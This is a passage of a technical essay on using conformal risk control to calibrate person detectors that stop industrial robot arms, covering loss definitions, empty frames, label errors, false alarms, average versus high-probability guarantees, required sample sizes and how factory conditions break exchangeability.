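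Under both losses, a box in the wrong place can offset a missed worker, as in the trolley example. Andéol and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the most confident boxes usually lie close to real objects, and they report that their experiments did not need a stricter loss. They also define losses that require a box to contain the object or lie near it, but did not test them. In a robot cell, a detector may draw a box every day around a high-visibility vest hanging on the same hook, and that box could offset a missed worker each time. A person detector should therefore use one of the stricter losses.

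The second step, which calibrates the margins, also bounds undetected objects, but a worker may count as covered by another worker's enlarged box. One-to-one matching would not allow this, and would also count a miss whenever a single box surrounds two people.

Measuring the uncovered area in this step, instead of requiring the whole object to be inside, makes the boxes much smaller. In the best settings for DETR, with a 5% limit, the enlargement fell from a factor of 1.58 to 1.06. However, an average uncovered area of 5% can mean that the detector cuts off 5% of every worker, or that it covers nineteen workers out of twenty completely and the other not at all. Even the first case can be dangerous, because the missing 5% may be an outstretched hand, which the robot arm would hit first. Andéol and colleagues recommend the area loss in general but say that some critical applications need the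 whole object inside the box. Measuring a robot's distance from the edge of the box seems to be one of them.

### Per frame or per person

A miss rate per person and a miss rate per frame can differ widely on the same data. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a detector that finds 9 of 10 lung nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. It finds 83% of all the nodules, but the average of the two scans' rates is 70%. Hulsman and colleagues calibrate the average per scan, because the rate per nodule can be high even when the detector misses a large share of the nodules in patients who have few.

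In a factory, the miss rate per frame can instead be lower than the rate per person. Suppose 90 frames each show a single worker, whom the detector finds, and ten frames show a shift change with ten workers each, half of them hidden behind the others and missed. The average miss rate per frame is 5%, but the detector has missed 50 of 190 people, or 26%. For a stop function, the rate per frame is probably the better choice, because the arm stops if the detector finds anyone in a group, but not if it misses a lone worker.

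Guarantees per person and per frame also rest on different assumptions. For a guarantee per person, the obvious method is to treat every labelled person as a separate calibration example. Andéol and colleagues point out that this implicitly assumes independence between objects in the same image. Four workers under one broken lamp are all hard to see for the same reason, so the designer learns less from them than from four workers in separate frames. A guarantee per frame requires only that the frames be exchangeable, and it allows any dependence between people within a frame.

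A designer who wants a limit per person can still calibrate on whole frames by defining a frame's loss as the number of people missed minus α times the number present. If the expected loss is at most zero, the expected number of misses is at most α times the expected number of people. The loss never rises as the threshold falls, and its maximum is (1 − α) times the largest possible number of people in a frame, so the usual rule applies with a limit of zero. With 1,500 people in the calibration frames, at most four per frame and α = 0.02, the rule allows 26 misses instead of 30. As before, the theorem requires that the lowest threshold bring every frame's loss within the limit.

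### Frames with nobody in them

A camera in a working cell mostly records an empty floor. Both the COCO benchmark and the second railway study assign zero loss to an image without objects. The zero is reasonable, since nobody can be missed there, but it lowers the average loss.

Suppose 5% of frames contain a person. The designer records 20,000 frames, 1,000 of them with one person each, and calibrates for α = 1% over all frames. A threshold is acceptable if (misses + 1)/20,001 is at most 0.01, which allows 199 misses. Misses can occur only in the 1,000 frames with people, so the detector can satisfy the guarantee while overlooking almost one worker in five, which makes the stop function nearly useless. In general, a limit of α over all frames permits a miss rate, among frames with people, of α divided by the share of such frames, here 0.01/0.05 = 20%.

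The remedy is to calibrate only on frames that contain people. Sandireddy calculated the threshold using only images that contained fire or smoke, and every scan in the lung study contained at least one nodule. The guarantee then applies to the next frame that contains a person, which is the case the designer cares about. Empty frames are still needed to measure false alarms.

Using a detector to select the frames with people can leave out frames in which it misses them. In the second railway study, Andéol and colleagues ran a pretrained detector with a low threshold over about 60 hours of video, kept the frames in which it found something, and then labelled every visible signal by hand. The data therefore excluded any frame with a signal in which that detector found nothing. This matters less for a first experiment on box margins than it would for a robot cell, where such frames are the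 most dangerous. A light barrier at the entrance, or a person watching the video, would be a safer way to select frames.

### People without a label

Every loss in the list compares the detector's output with the labels, so the guarantee does not cover people the labeller overlooked. If the detector also misses such a person, the miss adds nothing to the loss. If it detects them, the box counts as a false alarm. If no one else is in the frame, the frame counts as empty.

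Labellers and detectors probably overlook the same people, such as a worker in dark clothes behind a rack. If the labels omit 2% of workers and the detector finds none of these, a calibrated miss rate of 2% among the labelled workers means a true miss rate of almost 4%. Wrong labels have the opposite effect. On COCO, Andéol and colleagues found a statue labelled as a person and rows of books labelled sometimes singly and sometimes as a block. With 999 calibration people and a limit of 2%, ten posters and mannequins labelled as people could account for ten of the 19 permitted misses. The threshold then falls to compensate, which is safe but produces more false alarms.

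The lung study measured how much doubtful labels can worsen the results. Four radiologists had examined each scan. Of the 2,669 findings that at least one of them marked as nodules, all four agreed on only 928. Hulsman and colleagues made four sets of labels, requiring agreement from at least one, two, three or all four radiologists, and calibrated the same detector on each set to limit missed nodules to 10% per scan. They compared the results with those from a fixed threshold of 0.5, over 10,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves.

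| Radiologists who had to agree | Scans | Found at 0.5 | False alarms per scan at 0.5 | Found after calibration | False alarms per scan after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 277 | 71.29% | 1.66 | 90.74% | 118.35 |
| at least 2 | 197 | 83.35% | 2.06 | 90.65% | 14.24 |
| at least 3 | 98 | 90.34% | 1.70 | 91.35% | 2.25 |
| all 4 | 83 | 90.60% | 2.04 | 91.43% | 2.75 |

The calibration kept the miss rate within its limit on all four sets. On the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, the detector then produced 2.25 false alarms per scan, within the range of one to four at which such systems usually operate. On the set that included every finding marked by at least one radiologist, it produced 118 per scan, which would make the system worthless in practice. The detector had been trained only on nodules marked by at least three radiologists, and lowering the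 threshold does not make it better at recognising the others.

The loss in this study directly bounds undetected objects, unlike the box counts. Almost no nodule lacked a candidate box, partly because any overlap between box and nodule counted as a match, and partly because the detector kept up to 100,000 candidates per scan before removing duplicates. A stop function could use equally lenient matching, but some matches may then occur by chance, particularly when an image has more than a hundred boxes.

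### The price in false alarms

The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. Boxes that match no person do not count toward the loss, so a detector that marked every object in the hall as a person would satisfy the guarantee. Andéol and colleagues show a photograph in which the detector labels the moon as a kite, and they call the result technically successful because the real object, an aeroplane, also has its box.

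As the fire detectors showed, false alarms rise steeply as the miss limit gets stricter. Even with Sandireddy's best rule for combining boxes, one detector raised an alarm on 8.4% of harmless images at a miss limit of 1%, against 1.0% at a limit of 10%. A plant that tolerates one needless stop an hour, with a camera taking ten frames a second, can accept one false alarm in 36,000 frames. The 8.4% rate is about 3,000 times as high. An empty robot cell is easier than Sandireddy's harmless images, many of which show fog, clouds or lamps that resemble smoke or fire, but it would have to be easy enough to reduce the false alarm rate by that factor.

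False alarms from a fixed camera also tend to repeat. If calibration lowers the threshold below the score of a coat on a hook, the arm stops and can't restart until someone moves the coat. Each stop reduces production and adds to the temptation to defeat the safety function. The designer could require a box in three consecutive frames before the arm stops, which would remove isolated false alarms but not those caused by the coat. It would also delay the stop by 0.2 seconds, during which a worker walks another 32 centimetres towards the arm.

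The false-alarm rate is easy to measure. The plant can lock the cell with nobody inside and run the arm through its normal work for a day. Every box in the recording is then a false alarm, so the recording needs no labelling. The measurement does not affect the guarantee on misses unless the designer raises α in response.

Some methods are designed to limit both misses and false detections. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats each combination of settings as a hypothesis to test on the calibration data, corrects for the number of tests, and works even if the loss sometimes rises as a setting changes. On COCO it controlled three measures together: the share of objects found, the accuracy of their outlines, and a measure that counts every predicted object without a real counterpart as an error. *Efficient Precision Control in Object Detection Models* (2025) used the same framework to count ovarian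 follicles, with a target of 40% correct boxes. A simpler rule that controlled only the expected share of correct boxes let that share vary widely between images, with a median below the target.

A single loss can also combine misses with the number of boxes. Aldirawi and colleagues tested this on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration, 800 for testing and a loss limit of 0.33. The ordinary rule exceeded the limit in about 48% of random splits. This is weak evidence against the rule, since any rule whose average loss is exactly at the limit will exceed it about half the time. Their adjusted rule had an average loss of 0.31. Combining the two measures is a problem for a protective stop, because a detector with few false alarms may miss more people and still meet the limit. Separate limits prevent this, but there may be no threshold that meets both, in which case the plant needs a better detector.

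## A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one installed detector

A plant that calibrates its person detector for a miss rate of 2% gets a single threshold, and the robot cell may run with it for months. Because conformal risk control limits only an average over possible calibration sets, the detector above this particular cell may miss 1.5% of people or 3%, and it will go on doing so until somebody recalibrates it. A designer who asks for "at most 2%" could mean any of the following:

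- Average guarantee: the expected miss rate, over all possible calibration sets and new images, is at most α.
- High-probability guarantee: the detector actually calibrated has a miss rate of at most α, except with a small probability δ of having drawn a misleading calibration set.
- Group guarantee: the miss rate is at most α among people of a stated kind, such as those who are crouching, or in a stated kind of scene.

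### How far one detector can exceed the limit

The earlier example has 999 calibration frames with one person in each, and a threshold at the 20th-lowest confidence. The detector's true miss rate is the share of all future people that it misses at this threshold. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but its distribution over possible calibration sets can be derived. The derivation assumes that the people are independent draws from one distribution and that confidence is continuous, so no two people have the same value.

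1. Give each person a number *u*, the share of all people whose confidence is lower than theirs. For a randomly drawn person, *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The detector misses everyone whose confidence is below that of the calibration person ranked 20th from the bottom. The true miss rate is therefore that person's *u*, which is the 20th-smallest of 999 independent uniform numbers.
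3. The 20th-smallest number exceeds a value *x* exactly when at most 19 of the 999 numbers lie below *x*. Each does so with probability *x*, so their count follows a binomial distribution.

This gives

P(true miss rate > *x*) = Σ C(999, *j*) *x*ʲ (1 − *x*)⁹⁹⁹⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0 to 19,

where C(999, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of 999. A quantity with these tail probabilities has the Beta distribution with parameters 20 and 980, written Beta(20, 980). In general, when *k* = α(*n* + 1) is a whole number, the true miss rate follows Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*). As Angelopoulos and colleagues show, its mean is α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2). In the example the standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points.

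| True miss rate | Probability of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 47% |
| 2.5% | 13% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 3.0% | 2% |

Nearly half of the plants that follow the procedure correctly therefore run a detector whose miss rate exceeds the 2% limit. The average guarantee still holds because the other detectors' miss rates are far enough below 2% to compensate. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) similarly notes that the guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the tail determines how often a bad calibration occurs.

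With more calibration frames, detectors exceed the limit by less, but about as often. With 9,999 frames, about 49% of detectors would exceed 2%, but only 5% would exceed 2.24%. The relative spread of the true miss rates is roughly 1/√*k*, where *k* is about the number of misses the rule allows, so a large calibration set can still be too small for a strict limit. With the 999 frames and a limit of 0.1%, for example, the rule allows no misses, and the true miss rate has a 5% chance of being more than three times the limit.

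Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this spread on images of colon tissue. They calibrated a classifier many times, each time aiming for its set of possible tissue types to contain the right one in 90% of cases. With only ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained the right type less than 85% of the time. The Beta distribution predicts 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. With 200 images, they no longer saw this problem. Kladny and colleagues conclude that the average guarantee in effect assumes a fresh calibration before each round of use, which neither a hospital nor a factory will do.

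The Beta calculation needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability of the calibration frames and the next frame. Suppose we shuffle a fixed set of 1,000 frames, use 999 for calibration and keep the last as the new frame. The frames are exchangeable, but the 999 determine which one is left, so the probability of a miss, given the calibration set, is either 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the same distribution for exchangeable data, and this result holds for the long-run miss rate if the whole future sequence of frames is exchangeable with the calibration set.

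### A threshold that holds with 95% confidence

To get a high-probability guarantee, the designer can use the same formula and allow fewer misses. The sum at *x* = 0.02 must be at most δ. For δ = 0.05, it can run up to *j* = 12, which gives a probability of about 4%. The detector may then miss 12 calibration people instead of 19, so the threshold drops to the 13th-lowest confidence. This lowers the average miss rate over all calibration sets to 1.3%, but the plant gets more false alarms.

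Two general methods extend this to other losses. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, compute an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each threshold, a value that the true rate exceeds with probability at most δ. They choose the highest threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every lower threshold. Trying many thresholds needs no further correction, because the miss rate never rises as the threshold falls. The method can choose too high a threshold only if the bound is wrong at the point where the true miss rate crosses α, which happens with probability at most δ.

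In *Learn then Test*, the designer tries to reject, at each threshold, the hypothesis that the miss rate is above α. For a loss of 0 or 1, the p-value is the probability of seeing no more misses than were observed if the true rate were exactly α. When the loss falls steadily as the threshold is lowered, the designer can start at the lowest threshold and work upwards, stopping at the first hypothesis that the test does not reject. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes this order of testing for split conformal prediction. The table adds two lower thresholds to the earlier example.

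| Threshold | Misses among 999 | 95% upper bound | p-value for α = 2% | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 1.2% | 0.0002 | yes |
| 0.10 | 11 | 1.8% | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.15 | 17 | 2.5% | 0.30 | no, stop here |

On these data, conformal risk control chooses a threshold of 0.15, and both high-probability methods choose 0.10. Testing thresholds in order, starting from the most cautious, allows up to 12 misses at each. A designer who tested 100 thresholds in no particular order, with the usual Bonferroni correction, would need a p-value of at most 0.05/100 for each, which would allow only 6 misses.

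If even the lowest threshold fails the test, *Learn then Test* returns no threshold. For a safety function, this seems preferable to the convention in conformal risk control, which returns the lowest threshold whether or not it meets the limit.

The choice of confidence bound also makes a large difference. The simplest one, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires the measured miss rate to be below α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)). In the example this is 0.02 − 0.039, which is negative, so no threshold could pass. Bates and colleagues present it only as an illustration and recommend the exact binomial bound whenever the loss is 0 or 1. For fractional losses, such as the share of people missed in a frame, they offer a bound that combines two inequalities and would allow a total loss of 10 in the example instead of 12. But they prefer another bound that adapts to how much the loss varies between frames.

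### How many people a calibration without misses requires

The smallest sample that can support a high-probability guarantee is one in which the detector misses nobody. If the true miss rate were α, the detector would find all of *n* independent people with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out a higher miss rate with confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be at most δ, which gives

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

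For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so at 95% confidence *n* is about 3/α. The same formula applies whether the designer fixes the threshold beforehand or sets it at the lowest confidence score in the calibration set. In the second case the true miss rate follows Beta(1, *n*), so the probability that it exceeds α is also (1 − α)ⁿ.

| Miss-rate limit α, per person | People for an average guarantee | People for 95% confidence | Labelling time for 95%, at ten seconds each |
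|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 | 83 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | 299,572 | 830 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 2,995,731 | 8,300 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9,999,999 | 29,957,322 | 83,000 hours |

The numbers in the two middle columns apply only if the detector misses no one. With one miss, 95% confidence requires a sample of 4.7/α people instead of 3/α, and with two misses it requires 6.3/α. The detector also needs a true miss rate well below α to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is a third of α, it finds everyone in a sample of 3/α people only 37% of the time. At a tenth of α, it does so 74% of the time.

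Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires 6.9/α people, a little more than twice as many, whereas making the limit on the miss rate ten times as strict requires ten times as many. The people have to be independent, so a thousand consecutive frames of one worker do not count as a thousand people.

Even with enough data, the model may be too inaccurate to support a strong guarantee. In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) found that conformal prediction could not deliver the strong guarantees that safety-critical applications require when they used state-of-the-art classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They relate the result to top-*k* accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's *k* highest-ranked guesses. If the true class is among the first five guesses for 98%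 of images, a prediction set that must contain it 99.9% of the time needs more than five classes for some images. Stricter guarantees can make the sets too large to be useful. A person detector reaches its limit sooner because it cannot add boxes beyond those it has proposed.

### Whether an average is good enough

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, object to a guarantee that holds on average because a robot designer usually has only one data set. They build warning systems that predict when a drone will crash or a robot arm will fail to grasp a mug. In a simplified simulation, they used conformal prediction to calibrate many such systems for an error limit of 5%. The average error was below the limit, but many individual systems exceeded it.

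Their alternative comes from PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, and holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ over the training data. They add that reducing the share of bad systems is "non-trivial" in conformal prediction. This seems too pessimistic for a detector threshold and independent people, since the designer only has to lower the number of allowed misses from 19 to 12. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) also modifies the calibration so that it provides information about a single predictor, for engineering models with little data.

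*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for the average guarantee. Its example is a system that warns drivers of dangerous situations and should miss at most 5% of them, using only about 30 recorded examples. No high-probability method can prove this at 95% confidence with 30 examples, since a system with a miss rate of 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. An average guarantee of 5% needs only 19 examples. For an allowed miss rate of α, Luo and colleagues put the requirement at about 1/α examples, compared with 1/α² for the usual guarantees of learning theory.

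The comparison overstates the difference because its second figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 3,745 people for a limit of 2% and 95% confidence, even if the detector misses none of them. The exact binomial bound requires 149, and the average guarantee requires 49. The average guarantee therefore needs about a third as many people as the exact bound. This difference matters when each example is a near-collision, but much less when workers walk past the camera all day.

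Luo and colleagues also point out that the average guarantee holds even when failures are correlated, because it requires only that each new situation, taken by itself, be exchangeable with the calibration examples. Moments from the same drive may resemble one another, so that one missed warning makes the next more likely. They argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. They concede that the guarantee is less reassuring for the owner of a large fleet, although failures were not strongly correlated in their two driving datasets.

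A robot cell is closer to the fleet than to the driver, because it applies the same threshold for years to everyone who enters. The shared threshold makes misses correlated even if the people are independent. With 30 calibration people and no misses among them, the chance of missing the next person is 1/31, or 3.2%. If the detector misses that person, the chance of missing another rises to 2/32, or 6.3%, because the first miss is evidence that the threshold was too high from the start. With 999 calibration people, the chance rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

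The average guarantee may suit a manufacturer that calibrates a thousand cells separately, because good and bad calibrations will nearly cancel out in the total number of misses. If the manufacturer calibrates once and ships the same threshold with every cell, an unrepresentative calibration set affects all thousand. In either case, the average guarantee does not protect workers in a badly calibrated cell.

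### When a binomial interval is the right tool

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, show that the reasoning behind a different use of conformal prediction is invalid. In several papers on control systems, researchers recorded simulated runs as safe or unsafe and used the high-probability version of conformal prediction to bound the share of unsafe runs.

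In one example, a conformal rule uses two calibration runs. It predicts "safe or unsafe" if both runs were unsafe, and "safe" otherwise. For any chosen error limit E, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least E², the rule is right in at least a share 1 − E of future runs. If 30% of all runs are unsafe, both calibration runs are unsafe in 9% of cases, and the rule then always makes the uninformative but correct prediction "safe or unsafe". In the other 91%, it predicts "safe" and is right in only 70% of future runs, which is less than the 75% required when E is 0.25.

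The theorem holds, because 9% is more than 0.25², or 6.25%. But an engineer who takes the prediction "safe" as evidence that at most 25% of runs are unsafe is wrong every time. The theorem concerns how often the predicted set contains the outcome, and an uninformative set always contains it.

The objection applies when some people have no candidate box. If 5% of people have none and the limit on misses is 2%, the conformal answer will usually be an alarm on every frame, the equivalent of "safe or unsafe". That alarm counts as a success under the theorem, but the real detector cannot raise it and still misses at least 5% of people. If a low enough threshold would detect every person, the objection does not affect the Beta calculation, because confidence is then a continuous score and lowering the threshold reduces the misses.

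For a threshold that is already fixed, Coppola and Mazo recommend an ordinary binomial confidence interval, such as the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the detector misses 19 of 999 independent test people, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 2.8%. People for whom the detector draws no box count as misses. It therefore makes sense for a plant to calibrate the threshold on one set of people and then calculate a binomial bound on another.

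### Guarantees for one image or one kind of person

A detector that meets its limit overall can still fail badly for some people. Suppose 5% of the people who enter the cell are crouching, and the detector misses 30% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is just under 2%. A high-probability guarantee would not rule out this problem either, because it bounds the same overall rate.

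A guarantee for every single image would be ideal, but no useful one is possible without assumptions about the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by giving an arbitrary image, paired with any possible answer for it, a tiny probability ε and leaving the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. A calibration set of *n* examples contains this pair with probability at most *n*ε, so the method's output for the image is almost always the same as before the change. The guarantee must still hold for this image, and ε can be as small as we like, so the method has to include that answer with probability at least 1 − α. The same is true of every possible answer for every image.

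By this argument, a detector in the robot cell with a 98% guarantee for each image would have to raise an alarm on at least 98% of images of an apparently empty floor, because in some conceivable distribution each of those images shows a person nobody can see. A designer could avoid this by assuming that similar images have similar miss rates, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

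A less ambitious aim is to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares conformal prediction with uncertainty wrappers, which add an uncertainty estimate to each output of an existing model. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single predictions, which conformal prediction was not designed to produce. For sets of possible answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to individual cases. An uncertainty estimate could help a controller decide when to slow the arm, but it is still only an estimate, and the impossibility result applies to the combination too.

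Guarantees for groups are possible because the calibration set can contain many members of each group. The designer sorts the people in the calibration set into groups chosen beforehand and applies the conformal rule to each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. It requires only that the people within a group be exchangeable. In a robot cell, the controller can't apply a separate threshold to crouching workers, because a worker's posture is unknown until the detector has found them. The designer can instead use the lowest group threshold for everyone. Each group then has at most the misses its own threshold would allow, but the threshold for the group that is hardest to detect determines the number of false alarms.

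The rarer a group is, the more people the plant has to record to get enough examples of it. At a limit of 2%, each group needs at least 49 people for an average guarantee, or 149 for 95% confidence. The table uses illustrative group shares to show how many people the plant would have to record to expect 149 from each group.

| Kind of person | Assumed share of people | People to record |
|---|---|---|
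| Partly hidden | 10% | 1,490 |
| Crouching | 5% | 2,980 |
| In unusual clothing | 1% | 14,900 |
| All three at once, if independent | 0.005% | 2,980,000 |

If the 95% confidence has to cover the first three groups together, each needs 203 people instead of 149. This adds little work compared with finding rare cases.

More elaborate methods can fit thresholds for many groups at once, but they still need data from each group. Duchi analyses one such method, which predicts the threshold from features of the image, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*. In the leading term of the method's error bound, a group that makes up 1% of the data can exceed the limit by about ten times as much as a group that includes everyone. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method of the same general form can do better in the worst case.

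A plant could save recording time by asking employees to crouch in front of the camera. The group guarantee would then apply to people who crouch on request, probably in the open and facing the same way, while the workers it is meant to protect may be reaching under a conveyor with their backs to the camera.

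## What exchangeability means and how a factory breaks it

A guarantee calibrated on staged crouching does not carry over to real work, because the two kinds of images are not exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues define exchangeability for a sequence of random quantities, here the *n* labelled calibration frames Z₁ to Zₙ and the next frame in operation, Zₙ₊₁. The sequence is exchangeable if

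(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ₊₁) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), Z_σ(2), …, Z_σ(n+1)) for every reordering σ.

In practical terms, someone who received the *n* + 1 frames without their dates could only guess which one came last.

### Dependence, equal distributions and representative data

Exchangeable frames need not be independent. For example, an urn holds two red and three white balls, and three are drawn without replacement. The first ball is red with probability 2/5. If it is red, the second is red with probability only 1/4, so the draws depend on each other. Yet they are exchangeable, because reordering a sequence of colours does not change its probability. Red-white-white, white-red-white and white-white-red each have probability 1/5.

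Exchangeability implies that every frame, taken alone, has the same distribution, but the converse is false. For example, if you toss a coin and write the result down twice, then toss it again and write that result down once, each of the three entries is heads half the time. But heads-heads-tails has probability 1/4, while its reordering, heads-tails-heads, can never occur.

The same thing can happen in the robot cell. Suppose the light in the hall is equally likely to be good or bad in any given week, whatever it was the week before. A threshold calibrated in good light misses 2% of people in good light and 10% in bad light. A threshold calibrated in bad light misses 2% in bad light and 0.4% in good light. Every frame has the same distribution, half good light and half bad, but the calibration frames all share one week's light, and the new frame may come from a week with different light.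 The average miss rate over the four combinations is 3.6%, well above the limit of 2%.

If the light were instead chosen at random once, for both calibration and operation, the frames would be exchangeable again. They would also be dependent, since one dark frame would imply that all the others are dark. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives the general rule that averaging several distributions with independent draws usually destroys independence but preserves exchangeability. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence arises this way, and *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) therefore treats exchangeability and independent draws from one distribution as the same assumption for infinite sequences. A robot cell that runs for years produces a very long sequence, so in practice the assumption comes close to requiring one fixed distribution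 for the cell's whole working life.

"Representative data" is a looser idea than exchangeability. It usually means that a calibration set contains the various kinds of people and scenes in about the right proportions, whereas exchangeability depends on how the frames were obtained. A properly random sample may happen to contain nobody crouching, and the average guarantee already allows for this. But if somebody chose the clearest picture of each worker, the set may break the assumption even if it has exactly the right share of crouching workers.

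### Video frames, and a test

Suppose a worker crosses the cell and appears in frames 41 to 80 of a 200-frame clip. A random shuffle would almost certainly scatter those forty frames, so anyone could tell the shuffled clip from the original. Frames of one video are therefore not exchangeable in time order. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) makes the same point about robot time series. Its failure monitor calibrates on one number from each complete run, the highest anomaly score in that run.

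The designer of a person detector can do something similar by treating each passage, meaning one worker's continuous presence from entry to exit, as a single example. The designer might pick one frame at random from each passage. Passages are much closer to exchangeable than neighbouring frames, although two passages by the same worker on the same morning still share a lot.

A permutation test can check recorded data for violations. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it as follows.

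1. Before looking at the data, choose a statistic that would be large if the order mattered. To compare 50 passages from July with 50 from January, this could be the difference between the two months in mean confidence.
2. Calculate the statistic for the real order.
3. Shuffle the 100 passages M times and calculate it again after each shuffle.
4. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

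If 4 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 5/1,000. If the passages are exchangeable, a p-value this low occurs at most 0.5% of the time. The designer has to shuffle whole passages, because a test that shuffled single frames would probably reject exchangeability for any video, even one in which nothing relevant had changed.

A high p-value does not establish exchangeability. A test based on the difference in means misses changes that don't affect the mean, though other statistics can compare the whole distributions. The sample may also be too small to reveal a change. If 1% of January's passages happen under a new, difficult condition, a sample of 50 contains none of them about 60% of the time. And the test can only compare months the plant has already recorded.

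### Changes in a working factory

*WildFit* (2024) attributes most shifts in data from fixed wildlife cameras to changes in the background or in the mix of animals. A fixed camera above a robot cell has both problems, and several more that come from how people collect the data and respond to the machine.

Suppose a detector is calibrated on frames from one week and then used for years. The calibration frames share the same lamps, the same shift rota and many of the same workers, so they resemble each other more than they resemble frames from next year, as in the example with good and bad light. This breaks the symmetry between calibration frames and new ones even if the hall has no long-term trend. Wear and ageing sensors add a trend, which makes the distributions of old and new frames differ as well.

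After a forklift knocks a camera's mount, people appear at a different angle and size. The calibration frames were all taken before the knock, so new frames no longer have the same distribution as them. Dirt on the camera also changes the distribution, but it builds up gradually, so the guarantee doesn't stop applying on any particular day.

A threshold calibrated in June does not account for the low winter sun that shines through the loading door. If the plant instead calibrates on passages drawn at random from a whole year, the guarantee holds for a random passage from a similar year. It does not hold for December alone, when the miss rate could be several times the limit and be offset by lower rates in summer.

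When the plant issues hooded jackets and everybody starts wearing them on the same Monday, the distribution of people's appearance changes abruptly. Even a large calibration set doesn't help if it contains no hoods.

A new product line can break the guarantee even if no single image looks unfamiliar. In the earlier example, the detector missed crouching workers far more often than others, and its overall miss rate was just under 2%. If the new product requires work near the floor and the share of crouching people rises from 5% to 15%, the overall rate rises to 4.9%. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) deliberately caused this kind of failure by resampling tissue images to change the proportion of tumours. They consider this pitfall easier to overlook than a change in the images themselves.

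From the first day, calibration frames of staged walks differ in distribution from frames of real work, as do frames of people crouching on request. The staged walks are also dependent on one another, because a thousand walks by five employees show only five faces, five builds and probably five ways of walking.

Retraining the model makes the losses no longer exchangeable, even if the images still are. The old threshold was based on the old model's scores, and the new model may give the same worker a lower score. The plant can recalculate the threshold by running the new model on the old calibration images, provided that nobody used them for the retraining. This condition is easy to break, because engineers would most like to train on the calibration images in which the old model missed someone.

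**Workers who adapt.** Workers may keep well clear of the arm while the plant records its calibration images, because it does not yet stop for them. Once it does, they may lean in, turn their backs on it or take a short cut through the cell. Others may learn which route along the edge of the image doesn't interrupt production. Calibration can itself provoke such reactions, since a lower threshold causes more needless stops. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, state that existing methods break when people change their behaviour in response to a deployed model. Their guarantee holds only if the designer describes the possible reactions in advance.

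In most of these cases the images change, but the right answer for each image stays the same. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, call this covariate shift and distinguish it from concept shift, in which the relation between input and answer changes. Concept shift would occur if the plant put up a glass partition and decided that people behind it no longer count as people to detect. Reweighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, but not under concept shift.

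Exchangeability can also fail outside factories. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* lists weather, light and sensor conditions as likely to violate it in driving. Mehrtens and colleagues add that developers usually collect calibration data together with the training data, while the images in deployment come later and from elsewhere.

### The trap of splitting one recording at random

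Suppose the plant records 40 passages of 250 frames each, 10,000 frames in all. An engineer shuffles the frames, calibrates the detector on half of them for a 2% miss rate, and tests it on the other half. The measured miss rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 2%, and the engineer may conclude that the guarantee holds in this factory.

The test was almost certain to come out this way. Each half contains about 125 frames of every passage, so almost every test frame has a near-copy among the calibration frames, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. As with Sandireddy's random halves, shuffling makes the two halves exchangeable. The theorem therefore holds for another frame drawn from the same recording, but the shuffling gives no such guarantee for frames recorded next month.

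The number of frames also overstates the amount of evidence. If the detector found the worker at some point in all 40 passages, and the passages are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of passages that it misses completely is 7.2%. Recording at twice the frame rate would give 20,000 frames but would not change this bound.

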